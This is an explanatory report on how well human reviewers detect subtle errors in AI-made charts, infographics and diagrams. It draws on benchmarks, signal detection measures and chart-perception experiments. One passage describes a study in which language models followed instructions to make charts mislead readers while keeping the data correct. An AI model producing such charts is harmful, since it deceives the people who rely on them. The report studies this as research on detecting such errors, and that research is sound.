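# Can human reviewers catch subtle errors in AI-generated charts, diagrams and edited images?

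## What a reviewer has to check, and how detection is measured

A multimodal assistant is an AI system that takes in and produces pictures as well as text. People now ask them for bar charts, flow diagrams, infographics and retouched photographs. Many of these pictures contain factual claims, such as that sales rose by a fifth, that one enzyme acts before another, or that a bridge has a crack in it. Developers leave much of the checking to people. Google DeepMind warns that its image model may get facts wrong in infographics and annotated diagrams, and asks users always to verify "data-driven outputs". The reviewer may be the person who asked for the picture, an editor who receives it later, or a paid rater whose judgments a developer uses in training.

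Subtle errors, which change a picture's meaning but leave it looking plausible, are the hard cases. Whether a reviewer finds one depends on the reviewer's skill and attention and on how the assistant made the picture, since some methods leave numbers and code to check while others leave little besides the picture.

### How assistants make pictures

An AI assistant can write a program that draws a chart. According to OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT does this for some data-analysis tasks by writing Python and running it in a notebook, and it can also display the data as a table. OpenAI asks users to review the code, outputs and assumptions before relying on a result. According to Anthropic's *Can Claude produce images?*, Claude similarly builds charts and diagrams from HTML and SVG (text formats that a browser turns into shapes), but does not generate photographs or illustrations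 the way image generators do.

*DEEPCHART* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of chart-making from long documents, divides the work into three steps called extract, reason and visualize. Suppose a user wants a chart of revenue growth from a set of company filings. The model first extracts the revenue figures, then works out the growth rates, then writes and runs the plotting program. These steps produce a list of source values, a table of derived values and a piece of code. A reviewer who has all three can tell a misread figure from a bad calculation, but one who has only the finished chart often cannot tell that anything went wrong, because the program draws a wrong number as neatly as a right one.

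Reviewers don't always receive the code and data behind a chart. ChatGPT can return a chart as a static image, and when someone pastes that image into a slide deck, the code and table are not included. An SVG file preserves more than a pasted image, but its text may give only the coordinates of a bar, so a reviewer could measure the bar exactly and still not know where the number came from.

Image models instead generate the whole picture as pixels from a description, including the lettering and bars. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *IGENBENCH*, a benchmark of AI-made infographics, that image models handle pictograms and themed icons freely, while programs that draw infographics struggle with them and need a lot of template-building. But an image model's picture has no data table behind it, and no code ties the number 42 to a bar of a given height. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting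 guide* recommends putting a chart's numbers and labels directly into the prompt, then checking each number on the finished slide and any extra percentage the model has added.

So the prompt, including any data the user put in it, is the main thing left to compare the picture with. But when a chat model calls the image model, it automatically rewrites the user's prompt first, according to OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for developers. An error could therefore enter through words the user never typed. Developers can retrieve the rewritten prompt, but an ordinary reader of the infographic would have no reason to know it exists.

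Editing starts from an existing image, so a reviewer can inspect the original if somebody kept it. In inpainting, the user marks a region and the AI replaces it with generated content. OpenAI cautions that its image models treat the mask (the marked region) as guidance and may not follow its exact shape, so the area outside it may change too. If part of an image has to stay identical to the pixel, OpenAI advises pasting the approved edit back into the original. Charts made from code can also have earlier versions, since Claude can modify its visuals as a conversation develops, according to Anthropic's *Claude now creates interactive charts, diagrams and visualizations*.

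### What it takes to find an error

It helps to sort errors by what a reviewer needs in order to find them.

Reviewers can catch some errors from the picture alone. If a bar labelled 40 is shorter than the bar labelled 30 beside it, a careful reader can see the contradiction without knowing anything about the subject.

To catch other errors, a reviewer needs the source data, meaning the numbers or documents from which the assistant made the picture. For example, the spreadsheet may have 8.7 where the chart has 7.8, with a bar exactly 7.8 units high, so the bar matches its label. Similarly, in the infographic benchmark, Tang and colleagues asked for a chart of the world's most visited websites with 15 bubbles, and Google's Nano Banana Pro drew 16. The requested title doesn't specify 15, so a reader would have to count the bubbles and compare them with the list. Sometimes the reviewer also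 has to redo a calculation, as when a chart shows growth rates that the model worked out from the wrong base year.

A third group of errors, changes the user didn't ask for, can only be found by comparing the edited image with the earlier version. The IT division at Berkeley Lab, a US research laboratory, found such changes when it asked Nano Banana Pro for a holiday infographic of its yearly statistics with some new figures added. The section on content disappeared, and the section on security turned into an ice castle with a happy elf. Any reader would question the castle, but someone who had never seen the earlier version or the list of statistics wouldn't notice the missing section, because the edit left no gap.

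Other errors take subject knowledge to catch. One of OpenAI's sample prompts asks for a classroom diagram of cellular respiration, with arrows between the steps and labels for the main molecules. If the arrow for oxygen pointed out of the electron transport chain instead of into it, the labels could still be correct and the layout clean, and the reviewer would have no spreadsheet to check the diagram against. A biology teacher would probably catch the error, but the students the diagram is meant for probably would not.

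These classes describe the check more than the mistake, so a mistake can move from one class to another when the reviewer gets better materials. In *IGENBENCH*, for example, Tang and colleagues broke each prompt into yes-or-no questions that included the required details, so a checker could answer them by looking at the infographic alone. Someone with the source data had already done the difficult part. A reviewer in an office rarely gets such a list of questions.

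### Is it true, and is it AI-made?

All of the checks above are correctness judgements, in which the reviewer decides whether what a picture shows is true. Most experiments on people and AI images instead measure authenticity judgements, in which the viewer decides whether AI made or altered the picture, whether or not its content is true.

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) drew on 1,667 adults who had labelled face portraits "real" or "AI", one at a time. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026), 32 US government analysts made the same choice about photographs of people. The 50 participants in *MIRROR* (2026), who ranged from lay users to specialists in detecting AI images, also judged whether images were real or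 AI-generated. None of these tasks required participants to judge whether a picture made a true claim.

Whether an image is AI-made and whether it is accurate are separate judgements. ChatGPT can plot a bar chart correctly from a correct spreadsheet, and a person can misplot one by hand. In a case that Kamali and colleagues recount, accuracy was the judgement that mattered. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, an AI-generated image falsely showing a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster appeared on social media. Network Rail halted trains until it could inspect the bridge, which delayed 32 services. It needed to know whether the bridge was damaged, and a genuine photograph of a different broken bridge, presented as this one, would have misled it just as well.

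Reviewers of a multimodal assistant's output already know that AI made or altered the picture, so they don't have to judge its authenticity. The cues also differ. Kamali and colleagues tested training that taught analysts to look for malformed hands, plastic-looking skin, inconsistent shadows and garbled lettering, none of which appear in a chart that shows 7.8 instead of 8.7. The two tasks overlap somewhat, since garbled lettering is also a fault in a diagram, and the wrong clothing in a historical scene is both a sign of AI and a factual error. Still, a high score at spotting AI portraits is weak evidence that the same person would catch a wrong value in a chart. The authenticity studies are more useful here for their measurement methods, which apply directly.

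### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Researchers measure detection with two rates. The hit rate, or sensitivity, is the share of faulty pictures that a reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of error-free pictures that the reviewer flags. Both are needed because a reviewer who flags 70% of faulty charts but also 70% of error-free ones is not distinguishing between them.

Signal detection theory, which came out of research on the senses, combines the two. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, set out its simplest form. The observer has some amount of noisy evidence that a signal is present (here, an error in the picture). Faulty pictures tend to give more evidence than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap, so the observer needs a threshold and flags a picture when the evidence exceeds it. Performance depends on how far apart the two ranges are and where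 the observer sets the threshold.

The distance between them is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero is chance. The usual measure of the threshold is c, the criterion:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A positive c means that the reviewer is reluctant to flag, a negative c that the reviewer flags readily.

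If 5% of 1,000 charts are wrong, a reviewer with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10% catches 35 of the 50 faulty charts and misses 15. The reviewer also wrongly flags 95 of the 950 sound charts, so only 35 of the 130 flags, about 27%, are correct. The reviewer's d′ is about 1.8, since z(0.70) is about 0.52 and z(0.10) is about −1.28.

Whether this reviewer is good enough depends on the purpose of the review. Setting aside every flagged chart lowers the share of wrong charts among the rest from 5% to 1.7%, but someone then has to recheck 95 correct charts. Accuracy alone is a poor measure, because this reviewer judges 89% of the charts correctly, while someone who approved every chart would score 95%.

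The same reviewer could also set a different threshold without getting better or worse at telling the charts apart. In the table below, d′ stays at 1.8.

| Threshold (c) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Faulty charts caught, of 50 | False alarms, of 950 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (neutral) | 82% | 18% | 41 | 174 | 19% |
| 0.38 (the example above) | 70% | 10% | 35 | 95 | 27% |
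| 1.0 (reluctant to flag) | 46% | 3% | 23 | 27 | 46% |

A hit rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how well reviewers can see errors. Skinner and Giesbrecht make this point about long watches for rare targets, during which detection rates tend to drop. People may be getting worse at seeing the targets, or only less willing to report them, and researchers cannot tell which without enough false alarms to count.

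In the portrait study, Claude Fable 5 told real and AI images apart better than adults in their twenties did, but it was also more biased toward answering "AI". One of the vision-language models tested (AI models that read images and answer in text), it flagged all 132 AI portraits, but also 22.7% of the real photographs. Kim and colleagues put its d′ at 3.41, compared with roughly 2.4 for adults in their twenties, and its c at −0.97, compared with near zero for people of every age. Accuracy balanced between real and AI images was almost the same for the model and the young adults, at 88.6% and 88.5%. The exact d′ deserves some caution, because a hit rate of 100% has no finite z and researchers have to adjust such counts slightly before they can calculate d′ or c.

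Training can change either measure. Kamali and colleagues cite earlier work by Chen and colleagues in which training made people nearly 20 percentage points better at recognizing AI faces but 5 points worse at recognizing real ones. After a 30-minute session, Kamali and colleagues' own analysts gained 0.36 in d′ with no clear shift in c, and their accuracy on real photographs rose by 14 points. With 32 participants, the accuracy estimate is imprecise (the 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 27.7), but the d′ result suggests that the analysts had become better at telling real images from AI-generated ones, not simply more suspicious.

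The portrait and analyst experiments both used about as many AI images as real ones, which matters a lot when applying their results to everyday work. If half of the 1,000 charts were wrong, the reviewer in the example would raise 350 correct flags and 50 false ones, so 88% of the flags would be right. This percentage differs from the earlier one only because the base rate, the share of charts that are wrong to begin with, has changed, while the reviewer's skill and threshold have stayed the same.

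Measured detection also depends on the classes of error in the test. A reviewer who has only the picture has no evidence that a neatly drawn value is wrong, so for such charts the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate and d′ is zero, however careful the reviewer is. Suppose 25 of the 50 faulty charts are of this kind. The reviewer catches 70% of the other 25 but flags only 10% of these, the same share as of sound charts. The overall hit rate drops from 70% to 40%, and d′ from 1.8 to about 1.0.

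## How often AI-made charts and diagrams contain errors

Benchmarks measure how often AI-generated pictures contain errors and what kinds of errors they are, but only for particular models on set tasks, and developers replace the models every few months. People make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's image tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), though that total includes pictures of every kind.

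### Infographics

Tang and colleagues published *IGENBENCH* in January 2026. They collected 42,315 infographics from Statista, Visual Capitalist and an existing research collection, picked 600 that span 30 chart types, and turned each into a prompt that describes the layout and lists the data. An image model only has to draw the data in the prompt, without looking up or calculating anything.

They then used a language model to help turn the prompts into 5,259 yes-or-no checks, about 8.8 per infographic. Most checks come from a sentence in the prompt, such as whether the title has the right wording. Others cover requirements the prompt may not state: whether all the data items appear with nothing extra, whether they are in the right order, and whether sizes are proportional to the values. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, evaluated each image against its checks, and anything ambiguous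 counted as a failure.

Google's Nano Banana Pro, the best of the ten image models, passed 90% of the checks, but only 49% of its infographics passed all their checks. GPT-Image-1.5 passed 55% of the checks, and 12% of its infographics passed all of them.

Nano Banana Pro passed 90% of checks, but only 49% of its infographics were flawless, mostly because each one had to pass an average of 8.8 checks. If each check had an independent 10% chance of failing, about 40% of infographics would be flawless (0.9^8.8). The actual share is higher, so the errors cluster in some infographics. The model averaged about 0.88 failed checks per infographic, and since only 51% of its infographics had any, a flawed one averaged about 1.7. The clustering is much stronger for GPT-Image-1.5, where independent errors would have left only about 0.5% of infographics flawless.

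Prompts with longer data tables tended to get lower scores (a rank correlation of −0.56 across the 600 prompts). The ten models together passed 53% of checks on pie charts but 25% on bump charts, which plot changes in rank over time. Reviewers with limited time should therefore focus on big tables and unusual chart types, and should keep looking after finding one error. A correct title is almost no evidence that the data are correct, since the correlation within a given model between passing the title checks and passing the data-completeness checks was 0.04.

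Failures were most common on the data checks. Nano Banana Pro failed 16% of the checks for missing data and 14% of the checks on whether sizes and positions matched the values, compared with 2% of the checks on titles. The 14% is probably too low, because Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to miss subtle errors of this kind that human annotators caught.

Some of the scores may also be too high, because the models could have seen the original infographics in training. When Tang and colleagues repeated the test with 100 infographics published after December 2025, most models scored about the same, but GPT-Image-1.5 went from passing 52% of checks to passing 29%.

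Infographics drawn with code also contain errors. In *InfoAgent*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write whole infographics as SVG or web code from the same 600 prompts. The infographics passed 82% of the checks, and 32% of them were entirely correct.

### Charts made from documents

In real work, someone usually has to find the data before charting it. *DEEPCHART*, which a separate team of Tang and colleagues published in August 2026, tests both steps on 1,482 tasks. The sources are scientific papers, company filings and market reports, and the market reports average 218 pages.

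Suppose a model has to chart several companies' return on invested capital. It writes a single Python script that contains the source values it has picked out of the filings and calculates the derived values from them. It then gets the lists of source and derived values back, without the filings, and writes a second program that draws the chart. Experts had prepared correct versions of both lists, so Tang and colleagues could score each stage separately.

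Suppose that one company earned 870 million on capital of 10 billion, but the model copies 780 million from the previous year's column. The script correctly divides that number by the capital and saves 7.8% instead of 8.7%. The bar and its label match because the plotting program takes both from the same wrong entry. Tang and colleagues call such errors "hidden hallucinations".

Their visual score would also miss this error. A vision-language model answers yes-or-no questions about each chart's type, layout, trends and readability, but the questions on trends and order are supposed to avoid exact values. The chart can therefore pass every question as long as the company keeps its place in the ranking.

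They score the two lists with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's numbers that are correct with the share of the correct numbers that the model found. The rows below show how far the visual score and the data scores can differ.

| Model and sources | Tasks with a chart drawn | Visual score | Source values (F1) | Derived values (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, market reports | 98% | 74% | 0.20 | 0.45 |
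| Claude 4.5 Opus, data from scientific papers | 77% | 60% | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, relevant tables from filings | 86% | 54% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus, full company filings | 100% | 38% | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The visual score counts a missing chart as zero. When missing charts are excluded, the charts that Claude 4.5 Opus drew from scientific papers passed about 78% of their visual questions. The model had copied most of the source values correctly but then made mistakes in the calculations.

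The full filings averaged about 700,000 tokens (word fragments), and the test cut off whatever exceeded a model's input limit. Claude 4.5 Opus still produced a chart for all 50 tasks. Tang and colleagues suggest that some of the necessary tables may have been cut, or that the amount of irrelevant text made the right values hard to find. A reader wouldn't know from the chart if a necessary table was missing from the model's input.

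An F1 of 0.12 doesn't mean that 88% of the plotted numbers were wrong, because a number has to be within 0.01% of the reference to count. Rounding 8.73 to 8.7 is a miss. The matching also ignores labels, so a correct figure attached to the wrong company still earns credit. A model can also lose marks for listing different source values from the experts, which may be why Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on derived values than on the source values behind them. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how many charts would mislead someone, but they show that a chart can look right while its data are badly wrong.

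These scores are also from 2025 models on low reasoning settings, and newer models read pictures of data much better. *ChartGalaxy++* (Li, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested models on 1,266 questions about complex infographics. GPT-6 Astra answered 95.9% correctly, compared with 81.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This improvement should help with extraction, but the questions didn't require a search through hundreds of pages.

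### Scientific diagrams

Diagrams contain fewer numbers than charts and convey more of their meaning through labels, arrows and drawing conventions. *Can AI Draw Science?* (Chen, June 2026) lists the ways generated diagrams go wrong. Sometimes an image model ignores the task and returns decoration, which nobody would mistake for a diagram. The other failures are harder to spot, to varying degrees.

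Garbled text is the easiest of these errors to see. When asked for a diagram of a cell-signalling pathway, the open model Qwen-Image wrote "MOTOR" for the protein mTOR and "mTJRC1" for mTORC1. A biologist would notice at once, and even a lay reader might wonder about "MOTOR". Invented entities are harder to spot because a made-up protein with a plausible name looks like any other label.

A reversed relation can change very little in a diagram. Biologists draw activation as an arrow and inhibition as a line with a blunt end, so a diagram that shows the protein PTEN activating PIP3, instead of inhibiting it, may differ from the correct one only at the tip of a line. Readers who don't know a convention also won't notice when a diagram breaks it, for example by drawing a cell membrane as a single layer.

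Chen's pilot is too small to give reliable rates for these faults. It tested two general image models and a commercial product for scientific illustration on eight tasks, with 16 images from each system. The general models satisfied 80% and 64% of the required relations and components. The commercial product's lowest score was for text, at 0.74 out of 1.

Models also mishandle labels in mathematical diagrams. *Math-Vision Diagrams* (2026), a benchmark from August, found that this was the most common failure both for image models and for models that write code. The models added coordinates that weren't in the original diagram, left labels out, or put them beside the wrong point. Models that write code also miscalculated coordinates. Their code ran and drew a clean diagram, but the geometry was wrong. This fault was most pronounced in GPT-5.4.

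Some diagrams in the same benchmark had edges joining the wrong points, or showed sets as separate when they should overlap. Its paper describes these errors as immediately apparent to a human reader. That seems right for two circles that should overlap, but less so for one misplaced edge in a dense network.

A reviewer can't rely on one standard checklist for all these errors. *Towards Physics-Faithful Generation of Scientific Diagrams* (2026) points out that in physics, the number of things that can go wrong depends on the system in the diagram. Its benchmark therefore uses separate questions for each physical attribute, and an expert has verified the answers.

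### Image models released since

Newer systems have improved on the January results for infographics, but their output still needs checking. In September 2026, *InfoAgent* passed 93% of the *IGENBENCH* checks and got 59% of the infographics entirely right. It combines several models and tools, drawing text and numbers with code and illustrations with an image model, then checks each element and repairs the ones that fail. Without the repairs, it got 45% of the infographics entirely right.

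When Li and colleagues gave *InfoAgent* a request and a bundle of evidence instead of a prompt containing all the data, only 28.5% of 200 infographics passed every item on their checklist. The 59% result used a different checklist, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the drop fits the *DEEPCHART* finding that much of the difficulty comes before drawing starts.

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026 and Images 2.5 on September 8. Developers know the underlying models as GPT-Image-2 and GPT-Image-2.5. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the newer version as more accurate on infographics. The card has detailed tables on unsafe content but gives no number for accuracy.

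Outside tests suggest the gain was small. For *ChartGalaxy++*, Li and colleagues gave image models detailed specifications of 1,000 infographics and measured how closely the results matched. GPT-Image-2.5 scored 69.3 out of 100 and GPT-Image-2 scored 68.5, and both scored 86.2 for text accuracy. Nano Banana Pro scored lower overall, at 65.4, but higher on text accuracy, at 89.4. These are similarity scores, so they can't be read as error rates. A misplaced box lowers the score just as a wrong word does.

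*GenOlympiad* (October 2026) tests image models on tasks at the limit of what they can do. On its strict scoring, GPT-Image-2.5 got 14.9 out of 100 and Nano Banana Pro got 23.9. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first, GPT-Image-2.5's score rose to 33.0, which suggests that the image model often failed at determining what to draw. Everyday requests are easier, so these scores shouldn't be taken as typical. OpenAI's prompting guide already covers a later model, GPT-Image-2.6, which neither *GenOlympiad* nor *ChartGalaxy++* includes in these comparisons.

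### Are the obvious faults going first?

If developers fix the visible faults first, the errors that remain will be harder for people to find. *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the opposite task. When a model turns a chart back into a table, users easily spot a missing column, but wrong values are much harder to detect.

*IGENBENCH* allows a direct comparison of two models from 2025, because Tang and colleagues tested Nano Banana and its successor, Nano Banana Pro, on the same checks.

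| What the check covers | Nano Banana: failed | Nano Banana Pro: failed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 35% | 2% | 17.5× |
| Legend | 48% | 4% | 12× |
| Order of the data | 73% | 10% | 7.3× |
| Annotations | 46% | 7% | 6.6× |
| Axes and scales | 43% | 7% | 6.1× |
| All data present, none extra | 82% | 16% | 5.1× |
| Chart type | 40% | 8% | 5× |
| Sizes and positions match values | 69% | 14% | 4.9× |
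| Bars, points and other data marks | 56% | 13% | 4.3× |
| Decoration | 19% | 6% | 3.2× |

The newer model did better than the older one on every kind of check. Titles and legends improved much more than missing data or distorted sizes did, though decoration improved least of all. With the ten kinds of check weighted equally, missing or extra data and mismatched sizes made up 30% of the older model's failures and 34% of the newer one's. The share of subtle errors therefore rose only slightly, while total failures fell by more than four-fifths.

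The gains from GPT-Image-1.5 to GPT-Image-2 look more uneven, with image quality improving more than accuracy. Professional raters in *Qwen-Image-Bench* (May 2026) gave GPT-Image-2 9.48 out of 10 for image quality, up from 7.37 for GPT-Image-1.5, and 8.96 for matching the prompt, up from 7.64. On natural-science illustrations, *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (June 2026) reports smaller gains, from 0.60 to 0.66 for following instructions and from 0.69 to 0.70 for semantic precision. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks use different prompts and scales.

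A chart can be well laid out and still misrepresent its data. *ArtChart* (July 2026), a benchmark of decorated charts, scored layout and data accuracy separately. Averaged over nine methods, area charts scored 9.04 for layout but 5.13 for how well the shapes matched the data, while bar charts scored 9.00 and 7.71. Text can score lower than both. GPT-Image-2's bar charts scored 8.79 for data but only 5.68 for text.

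Axios' *Hands-on with ChatGPT's powerful new image engine* (April 2026) describes asking Images 2.0 for a mock newspaper based on the latest Axios headlines. The tool first used old articles, a mistake that only someone who knew that day's news would catch. It also made a mahjong cheat sheet that was accurate but lacked polish.

On balance, visible faults do seem to be disappearing somewhat faster, at least in pictures from image models. People can also now ask for an infographic without supplying its content. *Visual Generation in the New Era*, a survey from April 2026, includes a polished biomedical infographic that GPT-Image-2 made from a one-sentence request to research LIME, a method of drug design. Unlike the prompts in *IGENBENCH*, that request contains no data to compare the picture with, so a reviewer would have to go to the scientific literature to check almost anything in the infographic.

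## Experiments on reading flawed charts

Wrong sizes and positions are among the most common faults in AI-made infographics. A reviewer's ability to notice them depends partly on how precisely people can read charts, which researchers have measured since the 1980s. Those experiments used charts without errors, but they indicate how far off a bar has to be before people can notice the error by eye. Other experiments give people deliberately flawed charts, but the flaws are nearly always in the design rather than the numbers.

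### How precisely people read values

To read a number off a chart, a person has to make a visual judgement, such as how high a bar reaches or how wide a pie slice is. Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, ranked ten such judgements from most to least accurate, with some ties:

1. Position on a common scale, such as the tops of bars that share a baseline
2. Position on separate but identical scales
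3. Length, direction and angle
4. Area
5. Volume and curvature
6. Shading and colour saturation

They based the order on earlier research and their own reasoning, then tested parts of it in two experiments with 51 usable participants each. In the position-length experiment, participants looked at a bar chart with two marked bars or segments and estimated what percentage the smaller was of the larger. They could compare the positions of the tops when both started from the baseline, but had to compare lengths when the segments sat higher up in stacked bars. The position-angle experiment used pie charts and ordinary bar charts of the same numbers.

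Cleveland and McGill scored each answer with this formula:

error = log₂(|judged percentage − true percentage| + 1/8)

If the true answer is 60% and someone says 56%, the error is log₂(4 + 1/8), or about 2.04. Each additional unit means the mistake is roughly twice as large. Adding 1/8 keeps answers that are almost exactly right from distorting the scale.

In the position-angle experiment, the typical error, converted back to percentage points, was 1.9 for position judgements and 3.9 for angle judgements. In the position-length experiment, it was 2.5 to 3.5 for position and 5 to 6.5 for length. Errors of about 16 points or more made up 2% of the position judgements in that experiment and 10% of the length judgements. A wrong segment in the middle of a stacked bar is therefore harder to notice than a wrong bar on the baseline.

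People were much better at telling which of two bars was smaller. Participants in the position-length experiment got this wrong only four times in more than 2,500 judgements, but the smaller value was never more than 83% of the larger. The estimates of people in technical jobs were not detectably more accurate than those of people without technical experience, so a reviewer's expertise probably doesn't help with this part of the work.

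Heer and Bostock (2010), in *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, repeated the position-length experiment online, with 50 people judging each chart on their own screens. People again judged position more accurately than length. Heer and Bostock also added pie charts and bubble charts in the same format, and people judged the areas of bubbles less accurately than the angles of pie slices. Cleveland and McGill had ranked area last among six kinds of judgement in their own follow-up, *An experiment in graphical perception*.

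The ranking describes an average reader. Davis, Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment to study individuals, and point out that the ranking may not hold for everyone. The ranking also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) showed 105 people single marks with no axes or gridlines and asked them to estimate each mark's size as a percentage of the maximum. The typical error was roughly 11 percentage points for the length of a line and 19 for the area of a square.

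According to the curve that Lee and colleagues fitted to judgments of area, people would judge a square that fills a quarter of the frame to fill about 56% of it. They may have been judging the square's side, which is half as long as the frame's. On the same curve, doubling an area makes it look only about a third larger, so a bubble drawn at twice its proper size may not look badly wrong. But when people had a tenth of a second to spot an odd mark among identical ones, they did best when the mark differed in area. A reviewer might therefore notice that one bubble stands out without being able to say what value it shows.

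Decoration can make charts harder to read accurately. People judged the tilt of a line about as accurately as they judged position, but when Lee and colleagues also varied the size of the mark, people's answers were little better than random. Infographics often vary several features at once.

### How wrong a bar has to be

These results allow a rough estimate of what a reviewer can see. In the earlier example, the spreadsheet has 8.7 but the bar is drawn at 7.8. If the axis runs from 0 to 10 and the plot is 250 pixels tall, each unit takes up 25 pixels. The chart has no gridlines or printed values, but the reviewer has the spreadsheet.

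The bar should reach 87% of the axis's height but reaches 78%, so it is 9 percentage points too low. If people read a bar against an axis about as well as they compare two bars, their typical error is 3 points. If half of all readings miss by more than that and the errors follow a normal curve, the standard deviation is about 4.45 points (3 ÷ 0.6745).

The reviewer's readings will therefore differ from the spreadsheet even when the bar is right. To flag only 10% of correct bars, the reviewer has to ignore differences of up to 7.3 points (1.645 × 4.45). For the reviewer to catch a wrong bar 70% of the time, it has to be off by a further 2.3 points (0.52 × 4.45), or nearly 10 points in all, which is about one full unit on this axis. The reviewer would catch the bar at 7.8 about 65% of the time.

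Checking a whole chart is harder than checking one bar. With 12 bars and a 10% false-alarm rate on each, the reviewer would wrongly flag at least one bar in 72% of error-free charts. To keep false alarms to 10% of those charts, the reviewer needs a stricter threshold. A wrong bar would then have to be off by about 14 points, or 1.4 units, to be caught 70% of the time, and the reviewer would catch the bar at 7.8 only about 27% of the time.

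Gridlines let the reviewer make an easier judgement. If the chart has a line at 8, the bar ends 5 pixels below it when it should end above. Lu, Lanir and colleagues measured how small a difference in height people can see in *Modeling Just Noticeable Differences in Charts*. They asked 28 students which of two bars in a ten-bar chart was taller, and defined the threshold as the difference that people judge correctly 75% of the time. The threshold depended on how far apart the bars were, not on their height. In one of their examples, it rises from 1.2 to 5.4 pixels as more bars come between the two. A gridline touches the bar, so a difference of 5 pixels should be easy to see.

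A gridline helps less if the error doesn't cross it. A bar drawn at 8.2 instead of 8.7 still ends between 8 and 9, and the reviewer has to estimate its position within a gap of 25 pixels. Adding more lines may not help. When Heer and Bostock asked people to estimate the difference between two values on a scale of 0 to 100, gridlines made the answers more accurate, but lines every 10 units were no better than lines every 20. On charts only 40 pixels tall, lines every 10 units made the errors much larger.

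If a bar's printed value matches its height, reviewers don't need to judge the height. When the label is also 7.8, they only have to compare two numbers, and even a difference of 0.1 is clear. In a second experiment by Lu and colleagues, with 24 people, printed values nearly eliminated mistakes about which bar was taller, even when the difference in height was too small to see.

If an image model prints the correct 8.7 above a bar drawn at 7.8, the label could hide the mistake, because a reviewer who checks only the numbers will find no error. The best clue may be a neighbouring bar. If that bar is labelled 8.5 and drawn at the right height, it will be 17 pixels taller than the bar labelled 8.7, a difference far above the threshold.

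| What the reviewer compares | Smallest error likely to be noticed, on an axis from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|
| One unlabelled bar with its source value | About 1.0 |
| Twelve unlabelled bars with their source values | About 1.4 |
| A bar with a gridline it should have crossed | About 0.05 below the line |
| Two nearby bars that are in the wrong order | About 0.05 between them |
| A printed value with its source value | 0.1, the last printed digit |

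The first two estimates come from quick judgements, and a reviewer with a ruler would do better. The two estimates of 0.05 assume that the reviewer is already looking at the right pair of things, as Lu and colleagues' participants were, but in practice a reviewer has to find the pair first.

### Charts that mislead with correct data

A chart can also mislead readers even when every number in it is correct. Suppose two bars show 8.7 and 7.8, but the axis starts at 7 instead of 0. The visible parts are 1.7 and 0.8 units tall, so the first bar looks more than twice as tall as the second, although its value is about 12% higher. Researchers call features like this shortened axis misleaders.

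An inverted axis can make a chart appear to show the opposite of its data. *CALVI* (Ge, Cui and Kay, 2023) describes a 2014 chart of gun deaths in Florida whose vertical axis ran downwards. The chart made deaths seem to drop sharply after the state's 2005 "Stand Your Ground" law, when they had actually risen.

In *ChartAttack* (Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues, 2026), language models followed instructions to make charts misleading without changing the data. The 48 participants answered questions about these charts less accurately than about the originals. The experiment did not measure how often an AI assistant would make a misleading chart by accident.

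Misleading charts can deceive readers even when the accompanying text is factual, according to an experiment cited in *ChartChecker* (Biselli, Hartwig and colleagues, 2025). This matters for AI-written reports, where a reviewer may check the text carefully and assume that the chart agrees with it.

Wijnker and colleagues, whose work Biselli and colleagues summarize, tested several ways to correct the impression left by bar charts with manipulated vertical axes: an accurate version of the chart, visual and written cues that prompt people to use what they know about graphs, and written warnings. The effects were promising, but they do not show that a warning removes the distortion. Camba and colleagues argue that people need explicit training to recognize deceptive charts, and that more active training works better.

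Warnings and redrawn charts also help only after someone has found the misleading feature, which isn't certain because people don't always agree on what counts as a fault. In the user study for *VizLinter* (2021), a tool that checks charts against design rules, some participants rejected the rule that the vertical axis of a bar chart must start at zero. One said they had seen charts at work that broke it. A reviewer with that view might notice a truncated axis and still approve the chart.

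### CALVI, a test of critical chart reading

Ge and colleagues created CALVI, the Critical Thinking Assessment for Literacy in Visualizations, because earlier tests asked people to read only well-made charts. They merged two existing catalogues of chart faults into 11 types, which they called misleaders, and crossed these with nine types of chart. Four of the misleaders involve the scale: its order, range, direction, or uneven spacing between its values.

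One item is a line chart of a country's GDP per person. The marks on the vertical axis are evenly spaced, but their labels go from 10K to 20K to 30K and then to 31K, 32K and 33K. The test-taker is given the statement that GDP grew faster from 2000 to 2003 than from 2005 to 2008, and can answer that it is true, that it is false, or that the chart doesn't give enough information. The statement is true, because GDP rose by about 20K in the earlier period and 6K in the later one according to the labels, but the line makes it look false.

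Ge and colleagues tried the test on 497 people. Each person answered 15 "trick" items with a misleader, drawn at random from a larger bank, and 15 normal items with well-made charts. Only the trick items counted toward the score. The researchers then looked at how well each item separated stronger test-takers from weaker ones, and whether people gave the particular wrong answer the misleader would lead them to. After revisions, they kept 45 trick items.

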